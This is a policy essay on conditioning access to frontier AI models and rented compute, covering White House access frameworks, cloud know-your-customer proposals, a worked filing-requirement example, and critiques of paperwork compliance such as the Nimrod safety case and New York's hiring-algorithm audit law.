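In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished version of that story, also includes a White House official's response that the White House doesn't provide approvals for AI releases. Both accounts could be true if officials state preferences and developers follow them.

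The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished in September. By then a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted it released. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview.

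Companies were competing to become trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. Companies that wanted to join had no published list of what to document, so they couldn't comply even as a formality.

On 30 September the White House released an accord signed by President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* lists four commitments: internal controls on models, an internal team to check that the controls work, independent outside assessments, and a board committee to oversee all this. These resemble process requirements, but the companies agreed to apply them to themselves. The commitments don't cover what customers must show to get access.

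### What became of earlier application reviews

OpenAI used to review even ordinary products. When it opened its GPT-3 language model to outside developers in 2020, it put them on a waiting list and required a review before they launched anything built on it. Developers described what their product did, who would use it and how they would limit harmful outputs. OpenAI could refuse or restrict uses it considered too risky.

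OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its API in most countries in November 2021 and stopped requiring developers to register their applications a year later. In March 2023 it announced that better automated monitoring had allowed it to end the pre-launch review.

Microsoft also narrowed its use of Limited Access forms. From 2022, new customers for its facial recognition service had to apply and state a permitted use, and Microsoft had comparable forms for synthetic voices and for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. It later dropped the form for most Azure customers who wanted OpenAI's models, but kept forms for facial recognition and for customers who wanted to weaken the content filters or turn off abuse monitoring.

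Neither company is known to have published figures on how much misuse its reviews prevented, so ending the reviews doesn't show that they were useless. The number of developers was probably a major reason for ending them, since a company can read forms from a few hundred developers but not from millions, while software can monitor all of them. Daybreak brings back review before access, but only for the abilities OpenAI considers most open to abuse.

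The table compares these arrangements. "None known" means that no public route or document is known, which doesn't rule out a private one.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the customer must document | Published criteria | Appeal | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak | OpenAI, including for sales through Amazon Bedrock | Identity, business details and intended use | General factors, without thresholds | Support can't override decisions; some applicants can try again | Filters on requests; customers must report changes |
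| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Anthropic, with government approval for the access restored in June | Not public | None known | None known | Some safeguards on the model; checks on partners not public |
| GPT-5.6 Sol preview, June 2026 | OpenAI, with the administration's approval according to the Los Angeles Times | Not public | None known | None known | Safeguards on the model; checks on customers not public |
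| "Trusted partners" under Executive Order 14409 | Developers and the government together | Not public | None known as of September 2026 | None known | Not public |
| OpenAI's GPT-3 review, 2020–2023 | OpenAI | The product, its users and its safeguards | Guidelines on permitted uses | None known | Monitoring, which eventually replaced the review |
| Microsoft's Limited Access | Microsoft | Identity and intended use | Lists of permitted uses for some services | None known | Monitoring for abuse in some services |

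## The case for making providers ask for safety documents

OpenAI probably ended its earlier application reviews partly because it had too many customers to review. Cloud companies wouldn't have this problem with frontier training runs, because very few customers can afford one. Some researchers therefore want cloud companies to check their largest customers and withhold chips from those that haven't met their safety obligations. This depends on cloud companies being able and willing to refuse their largest customers, which seems less likely than refusing small ones.

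### Why cloud companies

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) write that governments learn about frontier AI development mostly from the developers, who have growing reasons to obscure the results. A regulator who suspects that a company has skipped a required report has few ways to find out and no quick way to stop the work. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies could help regulators do both.

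Their argument relies on the size of frontier training runs. They estimate that 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at roughly a third of peak speed. Using the chip's published peak speed and the same utilization, the number falls to about 38,000, but hardly anyone has that many either.

Few companies can supply chips on this scale. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, surveyed six companies that held most of the public cloud market in October 2023. Customers could rent H100s in only nine of the companies' 187 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres). Eight of the nine were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands. Advanced chips have since spread, notably to South-East Asia, and the survey left out smaller providers. But Google, Microsoft, Amazon and similar operators still control 48% of the world's data-centre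 capacity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Hyperscale Data Centers to Reach 67% of Global Capacity by 2031* (2026), though that figure covers all computing, not just AI.

These companies already have billing records for their big customers. They can also shut off rented compute at any point. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) emphasises this advantage over chip exports.

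If this is right, a government can get help from a handful of cloud companies, each of which serves several developers. Other industries already work this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some, and banks verify their customers and act to stop illicit payments.

Heim and colleagues want these checks to supplement the rules for developers, since a cloud company can't help enforce a duty that doesn't exist. Their main example of such rules was an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump has since revoked. But California and the EU now require large developers to assess and document their models' risks, so a cloud company in 2026 could ask for more documents than when they wrote.

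### The four roles

Suppose Larch, the detergent company, asks a cloud company for 4,000 H100s for 90 days to train its protein model. Heim and colleagues describe four roles the cloud company could play.

As a securer, the provider would protect the model from thieves with guards, locks and firewalls, and keep Larch's work separate from other customers' work. Larch would still have to train its own staff and control who can log in. Heim and colleagues think these ordinary measures can stop opportunistic attackers if the customer does its part, but not well-funded, persistent ones. They suggest that frontier models may justify stricter legal standards, like those for data centres that hold health or defence data.

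As a record keeper, the provider would store Larch's identity, its contract, and the number of chips and hours Larch used. It would normally share these records only if the law required a report or an investigator had the authority to demand them. If someone later used the model to design a toxin, investigators could find out who had trained it.

A verifier has to check records as well as store them. Larch might say it is training eight models, each too small to report, when it is really training one large one. The cloud company would compare that claim with Larch's pattern of use, ask Larch to explain any mismatch, and alert the regulator if the explanation was unconvincing. But it couldn't tell from usage data whether Larch had run a particular safety test.

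As an enforcer, the cloud company could withhold the chips until Larch proved that it had notified the government of the run. Once training had begun, the company could slow the work, take away some of the chips or close the account. Heim and colleagues add that a cloud company could write safety requirements into its own terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a law. They separate enforcement from verification because a cloud company might cut off a customer based on police intelligence, or find a violation that calls for a milder response.

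### Egan and Heim's customer check

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that the US government require cloud companies to check any customer whose total compute passes a threshold. They suggest starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. That much compute cost an estimated $50 million, so a customer who can buy it can also afford some paperwork. They would have the government review the threshold regularly, partly because better algorithms let developers get the same results with less compute.

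The cloud company would collect from the customer proof of incorporation, a tax number, and the names of directors and board members. It would also record the date of birth, home address, nationality and identity document of each person who owned at least a quarter of the customer or had substantial control over it. The customer would have to explain in general terms what the compute was for. The cloud company would check what it could against government registers, and report customers that showed warning signs from a government list, such as unexplained funding or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.

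Since a customer can buy more chips over time, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the customer reaches the threshold without completing the checks, the cloud company ends the customer's access.

Most of Egan and Heim's proposal conditions access on the customer's identity. They also add a safety condition that would depend on new law. In 2023 several leading developers made voluntary safety promises to the White House. If the government made those promises mandatory, cloud companies could, before giving a customer access, seek confirmation that it followed safe-development practices.

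Microsoft had already called for something similar, a know-your-customer programme, in its 2023 report *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. Its president, Brad Smith, presented such checks as a way to make AI development more accountable. Egan and Heim welcome this goodwill but warn that the government would need outside experts to avoid regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulator. Microsoft can also afford the checks more easily than a small competitor can. That doesn't make them a bad idea, but it is a reason to ask who else supports them.

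Egan and Heim take a lesson from banking, where American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting and evasion both rose sharply. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split theirs into smaller ones, a practice called structuring.

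### A filing requirement, worked through

A law could require developers to file their safety framework and test plan with a regulator before starting any training run above 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for the most advanced models. The regulator would issue a receipt, and a cloud company would not be allowed to supply the run without seeing it. This goes a little further than Heim and colleagues' suggestion that a cloud company could demand proof of notification, because the developer must also file documents.

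The cloud company first estimates the size of Larch's run by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed Larch is likely to achieve, and the run's length in seconds. An H100 can perform at most 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and Heim and colleagues assume a developer achieves 34% of that peak. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds.

4,000 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.05 × 10²⁵

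Larch is just over the threshold. If it files on time, the cloud company checks that the receipt is in Larch's name and that the size Larch declared matches its order, then releases the chips. The company doesn't read or assess the framework.

Larch might instead book the chips for only 40 days, which needs no receipt, and then keep extending the booking. The cloud company would send its first warning after 43 days and its second after 69. If Larch filed on day 75, training would continue, but the regulator wouldn't see the test plan until most of the training was over, too late for any test Larch should have run on the half-trained model.

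If Larch still hadn't filed after 86 days, the cloud company would have to pause the run. Larch could save the unfinished model and resume later, so it would lose time and money but not the work. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, four thousand idle chips would cost $192,000 a day, which would give Larch a strong reason to file.

Larch could file nearly empty documents. Its framework might say only that Larch takes safety seriously, and its test plan only that Larch will perform appropriate tests. If the regulator issues receipts automatically, Larch would get its chips as quickly as a company that spent three months on the same documents. A regulator that read the filing could withdraw the receipt, and the cloud company could then use its power to stop the run. But someone has to read the filing, and the cloud company is an awkward choice because it would be grading a customer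 whose money it wants, probably without any biosecurity specialists on its staff.

If Larch refuses to file, it gets no chips from this company or any other under the same law. It could still shrink the run, split it between two suppliers, buy its own chips or rent abroad. Larch's incentive to file depends on how unattractive those options are.

### Leverage over large customers

Larch is an easy customer to refuse, but Anthropic would be much harder. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Its spending for all of 2023 was $433 million.

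Cloud companies need revenue from such customers to pay for what they have built. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reported in June that infrastructure spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while the cash their businesses generated was growing by 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. A company in that position will hesitate to cut off a multibillion-dollar customer over a missing test plan. The shortage of compute reduces the risk somewhat, because other customers might take the chips, but few could take all of them. Left to themselves, cloud companies would probably be strictest with mid-sized customers like Larch and most lenient with the developers whose models worry people most.

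Some cloud companies own part of the developer they would have to police. Heim and colleagues point to the financial ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic. They see an unusually strong incentive for such companies to collude on false reports, since both profit when development goes quickly. A provider that competes with its customer could instead read the customer's test plan for hints about an unreleased model, or find fault with the paperwork when a delay would suit it. In 2026, Anthropic rented chips from SpaceX, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, also runs a competing developer, xAI.

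A developer with its own data centres, such as Google, has no outside supplier to satisfy. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to internal use, so that a company couldn't avoid them by running models on its own hardware. They accept that a company has little reason to report itself, so they suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections by the regulator. These may well work, but they are ordinary regulation, without a cloud company to serve as an independent third party.

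### Where a refused customer can go

A customer can try to stay below the threshold by splitting a run among several suppliers, the AI equivalent of structuring. Heim and colleagues think this would be impractical for the next generation of models. Each generation usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten suppliers to stay below it at each one. This argument is convincing for a run ten times the threshold, but a run like Larch's, only 5% over, needs just two suppliers. Cloud companies could share customer information to detect splitting, but because they are competitors, they may face antitrust problems if they do.

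The best recent evidence on leverage comes from the American rule of November 2026, which restricts how much compute foreign data centres can rent to Chinese companies. A person with knowledge of the Chinese developer Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company trains its Kimi models mainly on rented chips abroad (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried by The Business Times). The person said Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely, and that computing capacity in China couldn't make up the shortfall.

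This is one anonymous source's account of a forecast, and the same story gives another reason for delay, which is that American developers have made it harder to train on their models' outputs. The account still supports the premise that large amounts of compute are hard to replace. Other developers are less exposed. Analyst Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with the Chinese chipmaker Huawei.

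The rule has also led customers to look elsewhere. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has increased its efforts to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that some Chinese companies are exploring American and European data centres through local firms with no obvious ties to China, though industry insiders say such deals are risky and large enough clusters are hard to find.

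A filing requirement should drive away fewer customers than this. Moonshot can't change its nationality, so it must find other chips or do with fewer. Larch can get its chips by writing two documents, which costs far less than moving a training run to another continent. It would have a strong reason to leave only if it expected the regulator to reject an honest filing or feared that its secrets would leak.

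Customers can also avoid a provider's requirements by using open-weight models, though this mostly helps those who want to use a model and not train one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open ones on a general index of ability. On 3 December, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true lag could be longer, because companies may have had stronger models in private.

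Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open model six to seven months behind closed models in cyber abilities, which OpenAI and Anthropic reserve for vetted customers. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an earlier open model, did not achieve the most severe kind of exploit in any of 41 tasks, while leading American models did so in 20. But Kimi K3's safeguards also didn't block offensive work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Refusing an attacker access to a closed model therefore seems to give defenders about half a year, which is worth having if they use it to fix their software.

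Attackers would still need hardware. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, uses a configuration for Kimi K3 that requires at least 64 AI chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. That is beyond a hobbyist's reach, but it is a tiny order for a cloud company and would fall far below a threshold designed for frontier training.

Conditions on closed models already seem to push customers this way. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported in July that Washington's unpredictable approach to granting access to Fable and Sol was encouraging companies to adopt Chinese open models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, use of Chinese models tripled between May and June, while use of American ones rose by two thirds. But price could explain much of this, since DeepSeek's best model cost an average of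 $0.04 per test task, compared with $2.75 for Fable.

US policy may add to the attraction. In August the White House told American developers that Chinese open-weight models would not be tested under its voluntary framework, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported the same exemption for American open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted mandatory reviews for both open and closed models.

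Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that developers can't recall published weights, which makes the exemption hard to justify on grounds of control. A review can keep an open model's weights out of circulation only if it happens before release. This strengthens the case for a condition on training compute, which open-weight developers such as Moonshot must obtain before they have any weights to publish.

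### Common rules and international agreement

Supporters reasonably answer the worry about large customers by proposing to make the condition law. Customers then could not avoid it by switching to another of the country's cloud companies, and salespeople could explain that the government requires it. Penalties would also give providers more reason to comply, as they did for American banks after 1985. Some providers have close ties to developers, so Heim and colleagues suggest rules to keep the two sufficiently independent, and possibly licences that a provider could lose.

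A national law doesn't stop customers from using providers abroad. Egan and Heim therefore want an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fail to apply them. They would start with diplomacy, particularly with European countries and Japan. Heim and colleagues discuss a tougher version, a "club" whose members get advanced chips only if they apply the common rules to their cloud companies. A country that wanted to attract developers with lax rules, as Ireland attracted companies with low taxes, would then risk losing its supply of chips.

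Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the club could hurt the American chip industry, and that it works only while the United States and its partners make the best chips. China is already challenging that lead. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to Hindustan Times. Triolo expects 2027 to be a critical year for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

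## The case that required processes become paperwork

Larch could meet a filing requirement with two nearly empty documents. Sceptics of process requirements worry at least as much about the customer who files two hundred excellent pages, because they think specialists tend to write required documents for inspectors while the engineers work as they did before.

### Why inspectors end up grading documents

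Suppose a cloud company has one reviewer, and 200 customers each send in a risk assessment every year. At half a day each, the reviewer can read them all in about five months. To find out whether a customer works the way its assessment describes, the reviewer would have to interview engineers, watch tests and read internal messages. At three weeks per customer, one round would take more than eleven years, so the reviewer judges customers by their documents.

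A customer's safety documentation can become inaccurate without anyone lying. Customers notice which documents get approved and hire someone who has written successful ones before, and that person needs only a few facts from the engineers. If the engineers change the product a month later, nobody updates the file because the reviewer won't look again until next year.

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, plans and procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. An organisation without them looks negligent and may lose its funding. But following them strictly can interfere with the work, so the organisation lets daily work depart from the formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. It then has a reason to discourage close inspection.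 In one of their examples, schools keep track of students but do little to examine what they learn.

Lauren Edelman applied this idea to law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). American civil rights law banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do, and employers responded with visible steps such as equal-opportunity offices and written policies. Edelman and colleagues later found that judges increasingly accepted these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, which meant employers had helped define compliance. Something similar could easily happen in AI, where nobody has settled what an adequate risk assessment looks like and the first large developers' versions may become the standard. Edelman allowed that a symbolic office can still lead to real change, since the people who staff it may take the job seriously.

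In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power argued that British auditors were increasingly checking organisations' systems of control and paying less attention to the work itself. An auditor might confirm that a hospital has a procedure for reviewing errors without counting the errors. Power thought such an audit could fail by having no effect, or by pushing people towards whatever is easiest to audit. The second failure would be worse in AI development, where a developer might run tests with a clear pass mark and neglect the open-ended search for unknown dangers.

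Kimberly Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) suggests a financial motive for adopting compliance programmes even if they don't work. American law treats companies more leniently if they have internal compliance programmes, but Krawiec found little evidence that the programmes reduce misconduct. A company can therefore buy some legal protection with an ineffective programme, and the lawyers and consultants who sell these programmes have an incentive to recommend more. If Krawiec is right, a worthless safety document can be worse than none, because a cloud company could produce its risk assessments after an accident to show that it had taken care.

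### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft's safety case, a document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, had been finished the year before.

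In 2009 the government published *The Nimrod Review*, an independent inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave. Parallel Project Training's reprint of the summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says that the manufacturer BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case, the defence ministry's Nimrod team carried out the third, and the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

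BAE Systems had listed the danger that later killed the crew, a fire around the pipe, as Hazard H73, but never properly assessed it. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and Parallel Project Training records that H73 was both. Anyone who looked up H73 in BAE's part of the work could have seen that the assessment was missing.

According to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, none of the engineers or operators at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod fleet's home base, helped draw up the aircraft's safety case, and very few knew it existed. The supposedly complete document was handed over and signed off during a PowerPoint session. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. They were collecting support for a conclusion they already held, which is a poor way to find dangers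 in an aircraft.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote documents so long that trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors then checked the procedure rather than the substance. He also cited an earlier inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, where a former railway inspector made almost the same argument as Power, complaining that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

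We can't tell from one crash how often safety cases fail, and disaster inquiries don't examine the safety cases that prevented disasters. Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and he recommended that the ministry keep them. But he wanted the armed services to write them in-house, make them much shorter, and give a major role to the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of arguing that there weren't any.

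### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144 has imposed a process requirement on users of AI since July 2023. An employer that uses certain software to screen candidates or decide promotions must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If the software selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, and under official guidance employers don't have to act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

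For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

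The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% can fall outside the law, but a competitor that uses the same software and reverses those weights is covered. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to tell anyone, so the data don't support the conclusion that about 95% of employers broke the law.

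An employer without a posted audit might therefore not use such software at all, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues list seven explanations and call the situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a posted audit is breaking the law. They emailed the employers to check, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used such software elsewhere but had decided not to use it for its New York jobs, a real change in conduct that produced no audit.

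The published results were also remarkably good, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The incentives make it plausible that companies withhold bad results. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost far more, and a bad ratio on the company's own website would help the plaintiff. Any requirement for candid safety documents could create the same problem, because a customer that documents a danger also creates evidence that it knew about the danger.

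Even the audits that employers post may reveal little. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) mostly waited for complaints, but when the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. DCWP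 had testified that it hadn't received a significant number of complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach". Since most of the test calls never reached DCWP, the low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying.

The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used in the audit. All 32 had already published an audit, and the department did not check companies that had not. This is what one would expect if documents are much easier to inspect than conduct.

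The city promised to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full. Its inspectors will interview employers and ask for demonstrations of the software where appropriate. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, and said it relies mainly on complaints because its resources are limited. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no authority to investigate on its own initiative, whereas Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows this but the department rarely does it.

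The law is still in force, and the department has become stronger since the audit. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement under the new commissioner, Sam Levine. It reports that the mayor plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, and that a new research division has 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. These changes could fix much of what the comptroller criticised, but they would not by themselves change the rule that lets employers decide whether the law covers them.

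### Grading the developers' safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The ratings date from December 2025, before Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. SaferAI, the organisation that produced them, had also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

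These are grades for documents, not for how the companies behave. A company that tests its models carefully but publishes little will score badly, while one that writes a detailed framework and ignores it will score well. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card even though it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The scores don't measure the quality of the promised processes either. A company gets credit for setting a threshold for dangerous capabilities even if the threshold is far too high.

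A company's score can depend heavily on what is graded. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a rating project that also covers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

A company that combined the best provision for each criterion from the twelve companies' frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues see this as evidence that much better frameworks are feasible. A sceptic would reply that the company could achieve most of that improvement by copying its competitors' paragraphs, without running any extra tests.

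Many of the promises are also too vague for anyone to check. Companies write that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause in development. Seven of the twelve score zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may currently be more useful to companies working out how to manage risk than to outsiders who want to hold them to account. This conclusion is more hopeful than the sceptics', because writing a framework can help a company think about risk even if the document fails as evidence.

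### Coglianese and Lazer's defence of process rules

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) offers the strongest defence of process requirements. It compares them with two alternatives. A regulator can prescribe an action, such as fitting a particular filter to every chimney, which works if factories are similar and the regulator knows that the filter helps. It can instead prescribe a result, such as a maximum amount of smoke, which works if someone can measure the smoke at a reasonable cost. When companies differ too much for the first approach and the result is too hard to measure for the second, the regulator can require companies to analyse their own risks and make a plan to control them.

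Food safety is one of their main examples. A cannery and a slaughterhouse need different precautions, and inspectors can't test every package for bacteria. American regulators therefore require many food producers to identify the points where contamination could occur and set a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature. The producer must keep records and decide in advance what to do if the temperature is too low. Regulators make the producer do this analysis because it knows its equipment far better than an inspector does.

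AI seems to meet both of Coglianese and Lazer's conditions. Larch's protein model and a customer-service chatbot need quite different safeguards, and a fixed list of safeguards would soon be out of date. Many of the most serious risks still lack a reliable test. A sceptic who shows that process rules often produce paperwork therefore still has to say what would work better. One possibility is to make developers pay for the harm they cause, but they would pay only after the harm is done, and a large enough disaster could cost more than any developer can pay.

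This defence is weakened because a regulator that doesn't know which safeguards are right and can't measure the result will also struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one. Coglianese and Lazer recognise that this makes enforcement difficult. A food inspector can read a temperature log, which records the work itself, and check it by putting a thermometer in the vat, but a paragraph about a developer's commitment to safety contains no record of work that a regulator could check in this way.

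Planning is also more likely to change conduct when the solution suits the company. Birch removed a dangerous feature after its engineers had to write about it, and the feature probably wasn't worth much. If writing the assessment had shown that Birch should delay its main product by six months, the document alone might not have been enough to bring about the delay. How often such plans change conduct has to be measured, because it can't be settled by theory.

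### What keeps a process alive

The two sides imply similar advice about how to design a process requirement. The document needs a reader with the power to refuse approval. Nobody has to approve a New York employer's audit before the employer uses the software, and a regulator that issued automatic receipts for Larch's filings wouldn't provide this check either. The power to refuse isn't enough, since the Nimrod safety case had readers, including an independent adviser. The reader also needs enough expertise to recognise a gap like H73 and must have no stake in ignoring it.

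Reviewers can also refuse approval for bad reasons. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) draw on their experience on committees that approve research on human subjects. They report that members sometimes seemed more concerned with misplaced apostrophes than with ethical problems, but they still think outside review gives researchers a reason to take ethics more seriously.

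A company has to write its safety documents while it can still easily change its plans. The Nimrod's dangerous design dated from the 1960s, decades before anyone wrote the safety case. Haddon-Cave agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety specialists at the University of York, that it is counterproductive to reconstruct a safety case that engineers should have written during development. For an AI developer, the equivalent is writing a test plan when the training run is nearly over, or consulting affected people after the launch date is fixed.

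A drawback of early approval is that the project may change afterwards. Dawson and colleagues report that only a small percentage of studies get any monitoring after approval, and they know of no ethics committee that systematically revisits the ethical issues. They propose reviewing at least some finished projects to compare the harms researchers predicted with those that occurred, but warn that this could become another form to fill in. The review is more useful if reviewers examine the work directly, as New York's inspectors will if they ask employers to demonstrate their software. A provider can't do that for all 200 customers, but it could inspect a random ten each year without notice.

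Penalties are also needed, but they can have perverse effects. New York's fines are small compared with what an employer could lose by publishing a bad result, so it may prefer not to publish. California's penalties for developers who break their own frameworks give them a reason to write "may consider" instead of "will". A provider could avoid some of these effects by punishing customers much more severely for hiding a failed test than for failing it.

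## The case against leaving conditions to private or secret discretion

Many critics of access conditions object mainly to letting a company, or officials working in secret, decide who has met the conditions. They worry that providers will abuse this power, for example by refusing a competitor or someone who has criticized them, that refused customers will never learn why, and that checks will expose private data.

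### Rivals and critics

Elon Musk, who runs a competing developer, said he could reclaim the chips he rents to Anthropic if its AI harmed humanity. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison noted that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm.

Model providers already restrict their rivals openly. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products, and the company said OpenAI's staff had broken those terms. OpenAI replied that developers routinely test each other's models, partly for safety. Anthropic's condition was plainly about competition, but if a provider rejected a rival's test plan as unsafe, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it would have accepted the same plan from someone else.

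Providers can reply that they may get the blame for what customers do, so they need to be free to turn customers away. American law mostly gives them that freedom. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised a private company's general right to choose whom it deals with. Competition law limits that right when a monopolist refuses customers to protect its monopoly. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), the Court ruled against an Ohio newspaper that had refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new local radio station.

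Competition law also restricts agreements between competitors. One cloud company acting alone can usually refuse to serve Larch, but three that agree to refuse it take a much bigger legal risk. Shared safety standards could make conditions more consistent, but they carry more legal risk than one company's private judgement.

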